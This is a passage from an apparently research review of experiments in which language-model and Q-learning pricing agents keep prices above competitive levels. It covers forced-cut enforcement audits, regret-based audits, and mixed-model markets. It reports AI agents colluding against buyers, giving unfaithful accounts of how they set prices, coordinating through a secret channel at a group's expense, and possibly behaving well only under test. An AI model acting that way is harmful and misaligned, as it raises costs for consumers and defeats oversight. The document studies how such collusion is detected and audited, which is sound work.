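A third wording told sellers to prefer earlier profit to later profit. The average price over 12 runs was again 1.69. The instruction was probably too weak a control for this result to count against fear of retaliation as an explanation, because even a seller patient enough to sustain a cartel prefers its profit sooner.

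In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the profit wording in 21 runs. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.2, which gives an index of 0.43. If both sellers had always charged 1.79, each would have earned about 32.5, so prices must have varied widely between sellers, runs or periods.

The wording also affected the prices set by another company's model. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, reran both wordings with DeepSeek-V3.1. In the markets that used the original currency unit, seven per wording, the average price was 1.73 with the profit wording and 1.40, slightly below the Nash price, with the undercutting wording. The difference is nearly three quarters of the distance between the Nash and monopoly prices. The demand formula gives a consumer surplus per potential buyer of 0.48 at the higher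 price and 0.79 at the lower one.

### Results across newer models

In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in two-seller markets and eight of those nine in three-seller markets. They showed each seller only the previous prices and its own cumulative profit. The table gives the profit index, averaged over all rounds and two wordings.

| Model in every seller's role | Two sellers | Three sellers |
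|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | −0.68 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | not run |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | −0.59 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 |

Adding a third seller weakened the cartel-like outcome in every model that had reached one, as it did with Q-learners. The three-seller figures are rough because Lee and Park ran each wording only three times. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the profit-oriented wording, the standard deviation across runs was 0.69, larger than the average of 0.41.

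Most of the small open models earned less than the Nash profit, but this hardly makes them good competitors. With two sellers, a score of −2.20 corresponds to a loss of about 0.03 per potential buyer, so the Llama sellers must have been selling below cost, and buyers can't count on such prices lasting. Lee and Park also found that the models' stated reasoning did not reliably show whether they were holding prices up.

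Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested four cheap models in markets of four sellers, with 20 runs of 200 periods each. When every seller ran the same model, the profit index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini and 0.24 for DeepSeek. The GPT markets scored no better than the Nash benchmark, but only because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove buyers away. (Lee's main interest is in mixed markets, which a later section covers.)

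Lee concludes that the propensity to collude is a property of the model, but a comparison with Lee and Park casts doubt on this as a general claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.79 with four sellers in Lee's experiment and 0.19 with three sellers in Lee and Park's, although more sellers should make collusion harder. Lee's sellers had a 20-period history and notes, with explicit reasoning switched off. Lee and Park's sellers had neither the history nor the notes, and reasoned step by step. Any of these differences could affect the score, so a score describes how a model behaves in a particular set-up.

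*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) provides another example of prices going too high. Two patient copies of DeepSeek-R1 priced 22 percent above the competitive level, and two copies of GPT-5-mini priced 57 percent above it. With a Nash price of 1.47, the GPT-5-mini price was about 2.31, well above the monopoly price. Two sellers holding this price would have a profit index of only about 0.15, and consumer surplus would fall to about 0.11, a third of its level under a perfect cartel.

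When the patient GPT-5-mini sellers were told not to collude, their average price fell to 1.04, just above cost. Sellers that only stopped colluding would charge 1.47. The instruction seems to have lowered the price directly, so the drop is poor evidence that a threat of punishment had kept the price high.

### Auctions and divided markets

Fish and colleagues also had two GPT-4 bidders compete repeatedly for an item worth the same to both. The higher bidder won and paid its bid. Competition should push both bids up to the item's full value and leave the bidders no profit. One version of the prompt reminded them that lower bids mean lower payments, and the other that higher bids win more often. Across 12 runs with each version, profit per bidder averaged 11.5 percent of the item's value with the first reminder and 0.6 percent with the second.

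The auctioneer is the outsider and loses whatever the bidders keep. When the two bidders each made 11.5 percent of the item's value, the auctioneer received about 77 percent, compared with 99 percent with the second reminder.

Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing up the products. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), by Lin and colleagues, language models chose how much of each good to produce and divided the market between them. Lee describes an experiment with two firms and two goods, in which each firm withdrew from the good its rival could make more cheaply. Some of this specialisation saves costs, but it leaves the buyers of each good with a single seller. Lee also cites an evaluation by Agrawal and colleagues (2025) of collusion in double auctions, where both buyers and sellers submit offers.

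### The evidence for retaliation

Fish and colleagues argue that their sellers keep prices high partly because the sellers expect price cuts to start a price war. They looked for evidence of this in the sellers' written plans, in restarted games and in the prices.

Of the 88,419 sentences in the plans, only 239 mention a price war, fewer than 3 in 1,000. A program that compares the meaning of sentences classified 221 of these as closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and 60 percent of the 221 came from the profit wording, which also had the higher prices. Garra found a similar pattern with DeepSeek-V3.1. However, a model may write about price wars because business texts do, and sentences about avoiding one don't show whether the rival would retaliate.

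Fish and colleagues used restarts to test whether the plans affect prices. They returned each of the 42 markets to its state before each of periods 2 through 13, replaced one seller's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its insights. In 3,024 such restarts, the seller's next price was on average 0.039 higher than in the original run. The increase was 0.058 with the undercutting wording and 0.020 with the profit wording, which Fish and colleagues take as a sign that the profit wording already inclined sellers to avoid price wars. Implanted sentences that recommended undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. Both versions erased the insights, so the erasure alone can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

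This is good evidence that the model acts on its plans. It is weaker evidence that the model prices to avoid retaliation, because the implanted sentences included an instruction to avoid drastic price drops or constant undercutting, with price wars given as the reason. A model that simply follows instructions would raise its price without considering what its rival might do. The effect is also small compared to the 0.45 gap between the Nash and monopoly prices.

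Fish and colleagues used data from period 101 onwards to estimate how each seller's price depended on both sellers' previous prices. Garra repeated the calculation.

| Model and wording | Weight on own last price | Weight on rival's last price |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, profit | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4, undercutting | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, profit | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, undercutting | 0.83 | 0.17 |

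In the first row, when a rival cuts its price by 0.10, a seller cuts its own by about 0.01 in the next period, and roughly half of that cut remains one period later. Fish and colleagues describe this as consistent with rewards and punishments, and note that the wording with the higher prices also had the stronger response. This link between higher prices and stronger responses did not replicate with DeepSeek-V3.1, where the wording with the lower prices had the stronger response.

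There is also a problem with reading any positive response as punishment. A seller that cares only about today's profit will cut its price after a rival does, because the best reply to a lower price is usually a lower price. Under logit demand, it follows this fraction of a small cut:

(own share of buyers × rival's share of buyers) ÷ (1 − own share of buyers)

At the Nash price each seller has 47 percent of the buyers, so the fraction is 0.47 × 0.47 ÷ 0.53, or about 0.42. GPT-4's immediate response was 0.10, and its eventual response to a permanent cut works out to 0.10 ÷ (1 − 0.48), or about 0.2. The GPT-4 sellers therefore reacted less to each other than sellers with no interest in retaliation would have.

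Such a response would not deter cheating either. A seller that cuts from the monopoly price to 1.66, the most profitable cut, and returns to the monopoly price a period later gains 7.4 in the first period. If its rival follows the rule in the first row, the seller then loses only about 2.6 in total from the rival's lower prices.

GPT-4 might respond more harshly to a large price cut than to the ordinary price movements in these data. With the DeepSeek estimates, the same calculation makes the cut unprofitable, because prices were so persistent that a small response would take about eight periods to fade by half. Garra warns, however, that DeepSeek's prices levelled off early, so the estimates may mostly reflect sellers that had stopped changing their prices.

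Fish and colleagues also paired a seller using the profit wording with one using the undercutting wording. The profit-wording seller charged less than it did against another seller with the same wording, so it responded to its rival's lower prices. But it still charged more than the rival and earned less. Any punishment it delivered did not remove the rival's advantage from charging less.

Prices depend heavily on what the sellers can see. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) started from the design of Fish and colleagues and changed one feature at a time. Hiding the rival's price and replacing the period-by-period history with a summary lowered prices the most, though results varied widely over the five runs of each version. This fits the retaliation and imitation accounts equally well, because a seller can't punish or copy a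 price it doesn't see.

High prices could also result from high opening prices. Among Lee's four models, Gemini opened at the highest price and also settled at the highest. Two copies that start high and then mostly match each other could keep prices high for 200 or 300 periods without a strategy of punishing price cuts.

To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to force a price cut. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) sets out such a test for language models. The test compares the rival's response with how much of the cut a seller maximising its current profit would match.

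## Testing for enforcement by forcing a seller to cheat

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, an October 2026 preprint by Hieu Tran and Hong Yu, extends the forced price cut of Calvano and colleagues to language models. They tested Q-learners, small language models they trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), and larger models they only prompted. Some pairs of sellers made undercutting unprofitable, while others charged the same prices and earned the same profits but did nothing when one of them cheated.

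### How the audit works

The audit compares two versions of the same market:

1. Save a running market, including each seller's price history and notes.
2. Copy it. In the copy, force one seller to cut its price for a single period, either by 10 percent or to whatever price earns it the most in that period.
3. Let the original and the copy run on for several periods.
4. Measure how much lower the rival's price is in the copy, and divide this by the size of the cut.
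5. Compare the result with the share of the cut that a seller interested only in its current profit would have followed.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so two copies of a market would diverge even if nobody cheated. Tran and Yu therefore gave both copies the same random draws. To check that this worked, they also copied markets without forcing a seller to cheat. With a model on their own servers, the rival acted identically in both copies in 94 to 98 percent of cases. With models accessed through OpenAI's interface, which doesn't reliably repeat its random draws, the figure was 23 to 45 percent. This makes the OpenAI results noisier but doesn't bias them.

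Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the experimenters force one of them down to 1.63. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy and 1.81 in the original, it has matched the whole cut, a response of 1 per unit. A seller that cared only about its current profit would have a response of about 0.43 per unit and charge 1.73.

By the demand formula, the cheater earns 0.368 during the cut instead of 0.328. If the cheater then returns to 1.81 while the rival matches the cut for one period, the cheater earns only 0.229 in that period and ends up about 0.055 behind after discounting. If the rival comes down only to 1.73, the cheater roughly breaks even. Ordinary profit-seeking by the rival can therefore eliminate the cheater's gain, so Tran and Yu report punishment only when the response is clearly larger than profit-seeking explains and the cut is unprofitable. Across their markets,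 the profit-seeking response is between 0.29 and 0.44 per unit.

One of several checks used placebo sellers, whose only goal was current profit, to show how high prices can get without any fear of punishment.

Another check multiplied all costs and prices by ten. This doesn't change the incentives, so sellers in any equilibrium, collusive or not, would also multiply their prices by ten. But suppose a seller has a fixed habit of charging cost plus 0.50. In the original market, where the cost is 1, this gives a price of 1.50, just above the Nash price of 1.47. When the cost is 10, it gives 10.50, far below the Nash price of 14.73.

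Finally, the audit must be able to detect sellers that are known to punish price cuts. Tran and Yu told Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, to hold the monopoly price and respond to any cut by charging the Nash price for one period. The rival's price fell by 1.72 times the forced cut, and the cut was unprofitable.

### Q-learners in two markets

When a rival cheated by cutting its price, Q-learners in the pricing game cut theirs by 1.3 times as much, and cheating was unprofitable, which confirms the original result. But when Tran and Yu forced a rival to raise its price, the Q-learners also cut theirs, by 1.26 times the increase. This supports the suspicion that these programs react to any departure from their usual prices, although the reaction still counts as enforcement.

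The second market has two informed traders and a market maker who sees only the total of all orders and sets the price from it. Dou, Goldstein and Ji had tested Q-learners in this kind of market. In a cartel, each trader would order 0.53 units for each unit of value instead of the competitive 0.71, which would raise the traders' profits by an eighth.

Q-learners went 86 percent of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. But when one traded more aggressively, the other did not react, and the deviation gained 23 percent of a period's competitive profit. Q-learners that gave no weight to the future held back even more. When the programs also learned what their other possible orders would have earned, the restraint disappeared. The restraint therefore came from the faulty learning that Dou and colleagues described for noisy markets. In a market with very little noise, the rivals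 did respond, but the deviation still gained about 1 percent of a period's competitive profit.

### Deterred sellers and deterring sellers

Tran and Yu trained language models mainly with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model plays eight sessions with the same random draws, and GRPO makes a price more likely if the profits that followed it were above the group's average. Profits from later periods count, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per period, so a model can in principle learn that a price cut leads to retaliation. Most runs used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, in sessions of 16 periods. Before training, the model charged so far above the monopoly price that it earned 13 percent of the competitive profit.

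What the model learned depended on its training partner. In self-play, the partner was a copy of the model. The second partner was a scripted tit-for-tat seller, which opened at the monopoly price and then matched the model's price from the previous period. The third was a scripted cheater, which charged the monopoly price but, from the third period on, cut it by 10 to 25 percent in about half of all periods. After training, Tran and Yu paired each model with a copy of itself and ran the audit. In the table, profits and gains are relative to one period's competitive profit, and the last two columns refer to a 10 percent price cut.

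| Training partner | Price against a copy | Profit | Rival's response per unit of cut | Gain from cutting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| Cheater (first of nine runs) | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

The self-play model learned to charge a fixed markup of 0.50 over cost. It did so in all but 2 of 8,000 prices and kept that markup when the currency unit changed. Cutting the price lost money only because it was already close to the Nash price. Copies of the model never systematically undercut each other, so nothing in training linked one seller's price to the other's.

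In the trading market, the same model learned through self-play to place an order exactly equal in size to the asset's value. In one version of that market, this happened to earn as much as a cartel would. The model ordered the same amount when it traded alone, so its restraint did not depend on having a rival.

A seller that undercuts tit-for-tat wins extra customers for one period, then faces a matching cut in the next. The model learned to avoid this and held the monopoly price. Against its own copy it charged 2.00, twice its cost, but it did not respond when the copy undercut it. The same happened in all three training runs. The model had learned to avoid retaliation but had not learned to retaliate itself, because tit-for-tat never cuts first and so the model had never had to respond to a cut.

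The model was trained only to maximize its profit against the cheater, and it learned to match price cuts by copying its rival's last price. Matching was immediately profitable because the cheater usually returned to the monopoly price after a cut. When the model played against a copy of itself, the same strategy made a 10 percent cut unprofitable and so enforced a cartel.

Prices and profits do not distinguish the last two rows of the table. Both pairs charge 2.00 in nearly every period, and both leave consumer surplus at about 0.27, compared with 0.715 at the Nash price. Fish and colleagues estimated how a seller's price depends on its rival's previous price, but that method cannot work when prices do not move. The audit does distinguish them. When Tran and Yu put one seller of each kind in the same market, the deterred seller lost 0.49 by cutting its price, while the other gained 0.40.

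The difference matters to buyers when something changes, such as a firm installing new software. The firm can profitably undercut a rival that is only deterred, which benefits its customers, but it may lose money if the rival enforces. The distinction matters just as much if we hope that AI systems will keep one another in check, because a group of agents that have all learned to avoid punishment can look well behaved even though none of them would punish anyone.

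### How solid is the enforcement?

Only four of the nine cheater-trained runs produced copies that enforced a high price, two of them narrowly. In three others, the copies held the price at 2.00 and fully matched a price cut, but the cut was still profitable. In the last two, the copies drove each other's prices down to cost or below. With so few runs, the true share that produce enforcement could be anywhere from 14 to 79 percent.

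The gains and losses behind these verdicts are also close in size. From a price of 2.00, a 10 percent cut gains 0.395 of a period's competitive profit, and being undercut in the next period costs 0.434. If the two copies take turns being the cheaper seller forever, the original cheater loses 0.18 in total at a discount factor of 0.95. But Tran and Yu count only nine periods, which contain five gains and four losses, so the cheater comes out 0.20 ahead. A longer count might therefore change the verdict for some of the runs near the threshold.

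Small price cuts were also profitable in the clearest GRPO case. The price of 2.00 is above the monopoly price, so both sellers would earn more at a slightly lower one, and cuts of up to 5 percent raised profit even though the copy matched them. A seller that cut its price by 20 percent lost heavily. The model also matched price increases in full, so its behaviour is better described as copying the other seller than as punishing cheating. Larger Qwen3 models and a small Llama model gave similarly mixed results, with three of nine runs against the cheater producing enforcing pairs.

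### The price war that no language model found

The scripted cheater stopped cheating for ten periods if a seller responded with a price war, defined as a price at least 0.1 below both the Nash price and the price the cheater had just charged. In practice this meant a price of about 1.35. A price war cost the seller 27 percent of a period's competitive profit, but a seller that responded to every cut this way would earn 15 percent more over a session than one that ignored the cuts. A seller that matched the cuts would earn only about 9 percent more than one that ignored them.

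None of the language models learned the war unaided. The model almost never tried one. In each of the nine runs, it faced roughly 40,000 cuts and answered between 5 and 23 of them with a war. Training can only reinforce what a model does at least occasionally, and when the model makes the same choice in all eight sessions of a group, GRPO has no difference to learn from. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a training method that doesn't depend on comparing sessions, gave the same result in three runs. The delay before a war paid off does not seem to explain this. Tran and Yu calculated that a war in periods 3 to 6 would have earned about one full period's competitive profit more than matching, within the same session, and the training method would have credited the war with that gain.

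Matching is easier to discover by chance because the model only has to copy the rival's last price from the prompt, which does not include the war price. When Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompt, 12 of 19 trained versions of the small model charged that price nearly all the time, whether or not anyone had cheated.

Before training, larger models did not try the price war more often than smaller ones. Four bigger Qwen3 models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, started a total of two wars in response to 31,543 price cuts. Raising the reward for the war didn't lead trained models to use it either. Against a cheater that cut its price more often and more deeply, the war earned 19 percent more than any alternative, but the trained models settled at the Nash price.

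Q-learners, which try every price at random, did learn to use the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but they needed about 30 times as much experience as the language models had. With about as much as the models had, they learned it in only one of 50 runs. By contrast, people in the public goods game paid to punish free riders without being trained to.

### What happened when wars were forced into training

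If the war was missing only because the model never tried it, supplying examples should fix the problem. Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of the model's answers to a cheat with a war and updated the model as if it had chosen the war itself. The model learned the response in all four runs, and by the end 30 to 58 percent of its own answers to a cheat were wars. In the runs for which they report the number of cheats, the cheater cheated 2.4 times per session instead of 6.8.

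The effect of the examples depended on where they appeared in training. When the war price appeared in periods where nobody had cheated, the model mostly learned to charge that price unprovoked. When Tran and Yu ran the price wars but left them out of the training update, the model learned nothing from them.

The models did not reliably punish cheating after learning the price war. The table counts a pair as keeping prices high if its average price was at least halfway from the Nash price to the monopoly price.

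| Training of the model | Runs | Learned the war | Copies kept prices high | Copies enforced them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model against tit-for-tat | 3 | does not apply | 3 | 0 |
| Language model against the cheater | 9 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| The same, with forced wars | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Q-learner against the cheater | 50 | 49 | 14 | 10 |

In two of the four runs with forced wars, the model mainly fought after a cut from the monopoly price of 1.92, where the scripted cheater had always started. In a third it fought only early in a session. But its copies settled at 2.00, a price the cheater never charged. There they matched a 10 percent cut once and then raised their price again, so cheating was profitable. Only one run produced a model that fought cuts from any starting price, and every cut Tran and Yu tried against its copies lost money.

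Readiness to fight price wars can also wipe out the sellers' profits. In one run with fewer forced wars, the copies kept slightly undercutting each other until prices in all 40 sessions had fallen to cost or below, and in 38 of them the price reached zero. Two Llama runs that learned to fight price wars also ended at competitive prices or lower. Buyers would benefit while this lasted, but neither firm would keep using such software for long.

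### Prompted models

The models that Tran and Yu prompted but did not train rarely punished anyone. In the trading market, they ran 140 deviation tests on language models that had no instructions to punish, including some of the trained models. Two tests showed a significant response, about as many as chance would produce. In another experiment, where traders could message each other, between 79 and 84 percent of the messages from Qwen3-8B traders proposed acting together, but none threatened a trader who deviated, and no trader responded when one did.

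Many high prices in the pricing experiments came from the models' tendency to choose particular numbers. Mistral-7B set prices three quarters of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price in the original currency, but close to the Nash price when all amounts were ten times larger. It hardly reacted when a rival cut its price.

Tran and Yu also ran newer models with the prompts and notes of Fish and colleagues. The result for one of them, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, casts further doubt on the evidence that Fish and colleagues drew from past prices. Even when its only goal was current profit, the model's price followed its rival's previous price with a weight of 0.21, about twice the 0.10 that Fish and colleagues found for GPT-4.

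GPT-5.2 was the exception. When one seller was forced to cut its price by 10 percent, its rival matched the cut in full, lowering its own price by 1.01 for each unit of the cut, compared with 0.37 for a seller maximising current profit. Most of these sellers could retaliate, but only two of the eight sessions reached cartel-like prices. Of the other six, one settled above the monopoly price, one had two very different prices, two settled at low prices, and two still had falling prices at the end. Average profit was 14 percent above the competitive level, which is within the noise.

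In one of the two cartel-like sessions, both sellers charged 1.81, and one wrote in its plan that it was aiming at "preserving the stable $1.81 focal equilibrium". Tran and Yu rebuilt this session with the same notes and price history but told the sellers that only current profit counted. The response to a cut dropped from a full match to 0.40, about what profit-seeking alone would produce, so the model acted on the plan only when future profit counted. This is the best evidence so far that a prompted language model retaliates for strategic reasons, although it comes from four forced cuts in a single session chosen after the fact.

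The cheater's losses would not have revealed this. A price cut lost the cheater about 0.29 in the version that considered only current profit and 0.28 in the version that retaliated, partly because the cheater also changed its own later prices. Courthoud's self-punishing programs had the same problem.

### What a one-period cut can miss

A seller that tolerates a single price cut but punishes repeated ones would pass as harmless in this audit. A complete test would have to check every deviation a seller could make. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) points out that this is feasible with two prices but not with fifteen. An experimenter can at least compute the best reply to a fixed Q-learner from its table, as Calvano and colleagues did. Nobody can do this for GPT-5.2, because a language model's response depends on a long text that changes every period.

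The models were also tiny by current standards, with at most four billion parameters, and Tran and Yu trained them against simple scripts in two-player markets. A price cut that fell just short of a price war did not deter the cheater at all. The models might have learned to wage price wars more easily against a rival that backed off gradually. The results show that training against a punisher does not necessarily teach a model to punish, but they are weak evidence about what larger models would learn from longer training among many different rivals.

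### Audits that measure regret

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit that uses a seller's own records instead of forcing anyone to cheat. The seller's program records its prices, its sales and the probability with which it chose each price. From these records the auditor estimates the program's calibrated regret, which is how much more it would have earned by consistently replacing each price it charged with a better one while everything else stayed the same. A seller with low regret was already close to the most profitable response to its market, as a competitive seller would be.

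Two sellers that both charge 2.00 would fail this audit, because each earns 0.333 per period and could have earned 0.437 by charging 1.69 while the other stayed at 2.00. The deterred pair and the enforcing pair have the same regret, so the audit can't distinguish them. That may not matter if the aim is to protect buyers, since both pairs harm them equally. It matters more for choosing a remedy, because high prices that neither seller enforces may disappear as soon as one firm changes its software.

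Hartline and colleagues are sceptical of testing programs on simulated inputs. An auditor can try only a small fraction of the situations a program will meet, and a program might behave well only when tested, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. The forced-war results illustrate the first problem. Those models fought after a cut from 1.92 but not after the same percentage cut from 2.00. Starting from a saved copy of a real market would make the test more realistic, but a regulator may not be able to copy the market or the sellers.

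The regret test also has a loophole, because the auditor may not know the seller's costs. With the same demand formula, charging 2.00 against a rival at 2.00 is the competitive choice for a seller whose unit cost is about 1.63. A seller charging 2.00 whose real cost is 1 would therefore pass if the auditor considered 1.63 plausible. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) found Q-learners that failed the audit when the auditor knew their costs precisely and passed when the auditor allowed a wide range of possible costs. They suggest that regulators investigate which costs are reasonable for the industry.

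They also show that a more lenient regret measure, the one that no-regret programs are built to satisfy, would pass two sellers even when one steers the other into high prices that benefit both. The 2025 version of the audit also covers programs that never try some prices, by assuming the worst about what those prices would have earned. Hartline and colleagues stress that the verdict applies to one run of a program in one market, so a program that passes could still collude later.

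Reading what the sellers write takes less work than either audit but doesn't replace them. Among the nine models that Lee and Park tested, the most collusive reported its cooperative intentions accurately but gave an unfaithful account of how it set its prices. The model that explained its pricing most faithfully still charged more than the Nash price. In Tran and Yu's pricing runs, GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its responses and did retaliate, while Qwen3-8B, when it reasoned step by step, mentioned them in about 15 percent and did not retaliate.

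Regret can also expose collusion inside a team. *Colosseum* (2026) gives language-model agents a joint task with an explicit common objective and scores their actions by regret relative to that objective. Some agents can form a coalition and coordinate through a secret channel, at the expense of the group's task. Auditing the channel and verifying the claims the coalition spread each significantly reduced the collusion.

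## Markets in which the agents differ

Most of the pricing experiments so far paired an agent with a copy of itself. Real firms buy software from different vendors, give it different goals and feed it different data. Such differences also matter to whether AI systems will keep one another in check. The foragers Boehm described could restrain a bully because they saw what he did, they had weapons as good as his, and he had to go on living among them. When agents differ in information, skill or patience, one of these conditions may be missing.

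### How one different seller weakens the threat

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* analyzes two sellers that use the grim-trigger strategy but differ in patience. The cartel holds only if even the less patient seller is patient enough. A seller with a discount factor of zero will undercut its rival regardless of any threat of later punishment, so the cartel collapses.

The patience a cartel requires depends on its price. The threshold of about 0.39 applies at the monopoly price, but at a price of 1.60 the threshold is only about 0.1. As a partner becomes less patient, the highest price the cartel can hold therefore falls before a cartel becomes impossible.

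To model poor information, the paper supposes that a seller notices its rival's price cut only with probability ρ. If it notices, the price war begins. If it doesn't, both carry on as before. Cheating is then unprofitable when

δ ≥ G ÷ (G + ρ × L)

where G is the one-period gain from cheating and L is what the cheater loses in each period of the price war. The discount factor δ is the cheater's, but ρ describes its rival. A seller that can't see prices can't threaten credibly, however patient it is, and its better-informed rival is the one with a reason to cheat.

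In the pricing game, G is 0.074 and L is 0.115. The threshold discount factor rises from 0.39 with perfect monitoring to 0.56 if the rival notices half of all cuts, and to 0.87 if it notices one in ten. Very patient sellers need little monitoring. At a discount factor of 0.95, noticing about one cut in 29 is enough to deter cuts, provided the price war lasts forever.

### The measured effect on prices

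The experiments used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with ten runs for each pairing. The prompt assigned patient sellers a discount factor of 0.95 and impatient ones a discount factor of zero. In the information experiment, one seller saw its rival's past prices and the other saw only its own prices, sales and profits. A run ended once all prices had stayed within 5 percent of the lowest for 100 consecutive periods, or after 1,000 periods.

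| Sellers | Average price | Above the two-seller Nash price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two impatient | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| One sees the rival's prices, one does not | 1.58 | 7% |
| 32-billion and 14-billion-parameter models | 1.78 | 21% |
| Language model and fixed Q-learner | 1.51 (never settled) | 2% |
| Language model and Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 (never settled) | 8% |
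| Three patient | 2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient | 1.51 (never settled) | 3% |

Differences in patience and in information both lowered prices, as the model predicts. It is much less clear whether they did so by weakening a threat. The paper deliberately leaves the mechanism open and argues that high prices harm consumers whatever their cause.

In the run of the information experiment that the paper describes in detail, the seller without price data chose 1.60 in the second period and kept it there. The informed seller tried 1.65, got no response, and ended at 1.55. By the demand formula, the most profitable reply to a price of 1.60 is about 1.53, so the informed seller was close to ordinary profit-seeking. No cartel formed in this run, so the lack of a threat of retaliation could not have broken one up.

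The seller without price data could still have detected cheating. Demand had no random component, so if its sales fell while its own price stayed the same, its rival must have cut its price. The seller apparently made no use of this information.

In the corresponding run with unequal patience, the patient seller charged 1.65 on average and the impatient one 1.60. At these prices, the demand formula gives profits of about 0.264 per period for the patient seller and 0.298 for the impatient one. Both earned more than they would have at the Nash price, but the patient seller, which charged more, earned less than the impatient one.

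A difference in model size hardly lowered the price, although prices took more than twice as long to settle. The larger model held a fairly steady price early on, and the smaller one gradually followed it. The larger one then dropped to about 1.75 while the smaller stayed near 1.80. At those prices the larger model earns 0.343, slightly more than its share of a perfect cartel's profit, and the smaller one earns 0.300. The paper calls the two models a leader and a follower, but they could equally be described as a stronger agent taking a little extra profit from a weaker one that doesn't cut its own price in response.

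The Q-learners had trained only against other Q-learners, and settled Q-learners mostly lose their high prices even against unfamiliar Q-learners. It isn't surprising, then, that these pairs failed to settle. The contrast in the figures is somewhat too large, because for markets that never settled the paper reports the lowest price in the final period instead of an average.

The percentages for larger markets also need adjusting. They use the two-seller Nash price of 1.47, but more sellers mean a lower Nash price: about 1.37 with three, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. By these benchmarks, four sellers priced about 23 percent above the competitive level and five at least 15 percent above it. Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price for a market of three. (It also happens to be a round number and twice the unit cost, the kind of price that models in other experiments chose out of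 habit.)

In a smaller check with GPT-5-mini, with five runs per pairing, replacing one of two patient sellers with an impatient one lowered the average price from 2.31, well above the monopoly price, to 2.00. Two sellers charging 2.31 earn about 0.24 each, while two charging 2.00 earn about 0.33 each, nearly the monopoly profit. The change therefore moved the sellers closer to a perfect cartel, although the paper counts it as weaker collusion. Two impatient GPT-5-mini sellers charged 1.05, about as little as the patient pair that was told not to collude, so the instruction to be impatient probably also lowered the price directly.

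### Four models in one market

Lee also mixed the four cheap models (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and a DeepSeek model) in markets with four sellers. Lee tested every pair of models, with two sellers running each, and a market in which each seller ran a different model. With four sellers, the Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

The third column of the table shows the average across the single-model markets of the models involved. The last column is 0 if buyers are as badly off as under a monopoly and 1 if they are as well off as at the Nash price.

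| Market | Profit index | Average of single-model markets | Profit index by model | Buyers' index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | Gemini 0.88, Claude 0.95 | −0.01 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | Gemini 0.59, DeepSeek 0.87 | 0.32 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | Gemini 0.52, GPT 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | Claude 0.27, DeepSeek 0.39 | 0.69 |
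| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | Claude 0.25, GPT −0.32 | 0.85 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | GPT −0.48, DeepSeek 0.26 | 0.91 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.40 | Claude 0.16, DeepSeek 0.12, Gemini 0.09, GPT −0.29 | 0.94 |

Mixed markets had an average index of 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be chance. Lee argues that the effect of mixing depends on which models are mixed, with Gemini raising prices and Claude lowering them unless Gemini is also present. This is based on only a few pairings. The result for Gemini and GPT changed direction between two batches of runs, and after correction for multiple tests, only the market with one of each differs clearly from its single-model average, and only on one of Lee's two tests. In a quantity-setting experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), which Lee describes, models from different companies also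 colluded about as much as copies of the same model.

The opening prices explain much of the pattern. Every Gemini seller in every run opened at 3.00, and every Claude seller at 2.50. Both then lowered their prices for about 30 periods and almost stopped changing them, so prices tended to level off higher in markets that included Gemini. GPT sellers never stopped adjusting their prices. Prices settled in only 11 of the 100 runs that included GPT, compared with 102 of the 120 without it.

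In markets that paired Gemini with DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. This six-cent difference gave DeepSeek a much larger share of the gains. Gemini also earned well above the competitive profit, and the buyers paid for both sellers' gains. DeepSeek's index was 0.87, far above the 0.24 it reached among its own copies. Across the six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee finds the same order in the market with one seller of each model, except that Claude was slightly ahead of DeepSeek.

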